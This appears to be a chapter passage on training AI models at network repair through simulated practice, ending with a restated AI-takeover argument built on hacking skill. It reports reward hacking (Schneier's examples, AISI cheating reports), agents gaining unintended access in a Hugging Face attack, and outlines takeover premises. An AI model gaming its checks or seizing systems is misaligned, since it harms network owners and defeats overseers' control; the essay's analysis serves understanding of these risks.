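People have written an enormous amount about operating networks, including manuals, source code and answers to strangers' questions. A developer can build a practice environment from ordinary software, break it, and restore it to its original state in seconds. A program can often check whether the AI model succeeded, for example by requesting a website's home page. Since both the environment and the model are software, developers can run thousands of attempts at once.

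Lohn thinks a model could eventually know more about security than any person does, because no one has mastered all of the field's specialities, which range from compiler design to web interfaces. He also suggests that an AI agent could fight simulated cyber battles against itself, much as programs have taught themselves chess and Go.

A simple form of reinforcement learning on network repairs would go through these steps:

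1. A program builds a small network and introduces a fault without telling the model, as NetArena's generator does for its tests.
2. Twenty copies of the model each try to repair their own copy of the network.
3. Another program checks each network and gives a reward for every success.
4. Training changes the weights so that the choices in the successful attempts become more likely.
5. The system throws away the used networks, builds new ones with other faults, and repeats the process.

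By the same formula for repeated attempts, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. If it never succeeds, all twenty attempts get the same reward, so training can't reinforce one over another. The written material matters so much because a model that has read thousands of explanations of DNS will occasionally get a repair right, and practice can then make it succeed most of the time. The models in the multiplication experiments had also seen some worked examples before reinforcement learning began. Developers can also start with easier faults so that the model succeeds more often at first.

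Digital learners have an advantage over people at the fourth step. Twenty apprentices who each repaired a different network would have to explain to one another what they had learned, and some of it would get lost. The twenty copies all contribute to one set of weights, so every later copy has learned from all of their attempts. Bostrom calls this memory sharing, and he imagines a billion copies that each know everything any of them learned in the past hour. Large language models don't share memories this way while they work, but developers already pool the experience of many copies during training.

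Such training can improve a model within weeks. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, then continued its reinforcement learning for three weeks. The model's score rose from 28 to 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Lautier describes as a test where the model types commands in a terminal until it has finished a task. Mistral says the improved version also used 30 percent fewer output tokens. Mistral measured the preview's score itself and also used feedback from early users, so practice may not account for the whole gain.

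Practice on one task doesn't always improve performance on a related one. Meta's Code World Model, for example, got better at predicting what code would do but not at repairing software. Improvement on a terminal test also doesn't establish how well a model would operate a company's network, where much of the work is finding out what the other machines are doing.

### What a simulated network leaves out

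A simulated network is useful for practice because its builders know everything about it and can restore it at will. A live network has neither property. If an agent deletes a hospital's records and no backup exists, nobody can restore them so that the agent can try again. People can also pause an agent by saving its context and restoring it a week later, but the live network will have changed by then.

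Repairs are also harder to check on a live network. The training program has a record of the fault it introduced, so it can check whether the repair was right. On a real network, nobody may know the cause, and a service that works again might have recovered by itself. Whoever wants to reward the agent for a correct repair then lacks the same information about the network's state that the agent lacked when diagnosing the fault.

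The simulation may also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose its builders forgot that other computers keep old copies of DNS records, so in the simulation every correction takes effect at once. An agent that practised there would learn that a repair is wrong if it doesn't work immediately. At the library it would correct the record, see another timeout, and change the record back. Builders can reduce this danger by varying the simulated networks, such as by keeping old records for a few seconds in one and a day in another, but they can vary only the conditions they think of.

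Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking* describes systems that met the literal goal of their training but not the intended one. In a soccer simulation, an AI learned to kick the ball out of bounds so that the goalkeeper would have to throw it back in, leaving the goal undefended. A robot vacuum cleaner trained not to bump into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. In the same way, a checking program that tests only whether the library's home page loads would reward an agent that put a copy of the page on the wrong machine. AISI's reports of cheating in its cyber evaluations suggest this problem affects leading models too.

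Schneier thinks the ambiguity of most real systems protects them for now. Lohn says it isn't clear how easy it is to generate training data or how many parts of security would benefit from it, and he notes that there is always less data about an attacker's newest tactics. Both wrote before the 2026 results. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggests that training can now produce skill on unfamiliar networks, but Zero Energy is also a simulation.

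### Whose advantage is cheap practice?

A human trainee given the same simulators could break a network, try to repair it, find out at once whether she had succeeded, and start again with a new one. She would learn much faster than an apprentice who has to wait for something to go wrong at work. Pilots use flight simulators for the same reason, and many network engineers already practise on virtual machines. Resets and automatic checking help any learner who can use them, so how easy it is to practise depends largely on the task.

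A task is easy to practise when somebody can copy it accurately and score the result, and it doesn't have to be digital. Schneier uses chess as an example of a task whose rules, goal and feedback are all precise. People played chess on wooden boards for centuries before anyone wrote a program for it, but a computer can reproduce it completely. The hospital's live network is digital, but nobody can practise on it easily.

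A digital learner does get more out of the same simulators than a human does. If 10,000 practice repairs take an hour each, a trainee who works 40 hours a week needs 250 weeks to do them all, or almost five years without a holiday. A thousand copies of a model need ten hours. A thousand trainees would also need ten hours, but each would have done only ten repairs, whereas the model's weights can reflect all 10,000.

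However, people probably learn more from each attempt. A good trainee who has once been misled by an old DNS record will remember it, while a model may need many examples before its behaviour changes reliably. If the model needs a thousand times as many repairs to learn the same thing, the advantage in numbers disappears, although every copy then has the skill. Nobody has measured this ratio for network operations in general, and it may vary greatly between skills.

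Whether practice is easy to get therefore depends on both the task and the learner, just as an agent's success in the earlier examples depended on both the model and its tools. Being digital lets a model use a good simulator on a scale that no person can, but it adds very little where no good simulator exists. This is a reason to expect AI systems to improve quickly at some network tasks. It doesn't support the same expectation for tasks that depend on a particular organisation's habits, or on persuading its staff to reveal what the records leave out.

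### The takeover premise without "native"

The step in takeover arguments that relies on hacking can now do without steps 3 to 6 of the numbered argument, about common stuff and direct perception. A version that uses only measurable claims would look like this:

1. A particular model, working through a particular interface, has a known chance of completing certain network tasks against certain defences.
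2. The model has access to networks where completing those tasks would give it control of something valuable, or it can obtain that access.
3. Enough hardware is available to run as many copies as it needs.
4. The attempts differ enough for repetition to help, and the owners don't notice the failures and respond in time.
5. So the model could take control of systems without their owners' permission.

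This is close to Karnofsky's argument, which had no need of a special kinship between AI and software.

The restated argument is in some ways more worrying than the original, because nobody can dismiss it by pointing out a fallacy. AISI's tests provide evidence for the first premise, but only for simulated networks. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can obtain access that nobody meant to give them. It also showed that a developer may supply the hardware, since OpenAI was running the agents. The fourth premise has the least evidence, because AISI's published ranges had no defenders who could respond.

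Even if all four premises are true, a takeover doesn't follow. It would also require three things that skill with networks doesn't establish: that the model would attempt it, that control of some computers would lead to control over society, and that people would be unable to reverse it.

Stating the argument this way also shows who could make each premise false. A developer that keeps its weights secure can decide how many copies run and which tools they have. Mistral gave up that control over Large 4 when it published the weights. It reports that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but that figure is for the version it released, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. For Large 4, whether the second and fourth premises hold now depends mostly on the people who run the networks, because they decide what an outsider can reach and whether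 anyone monitors activity.
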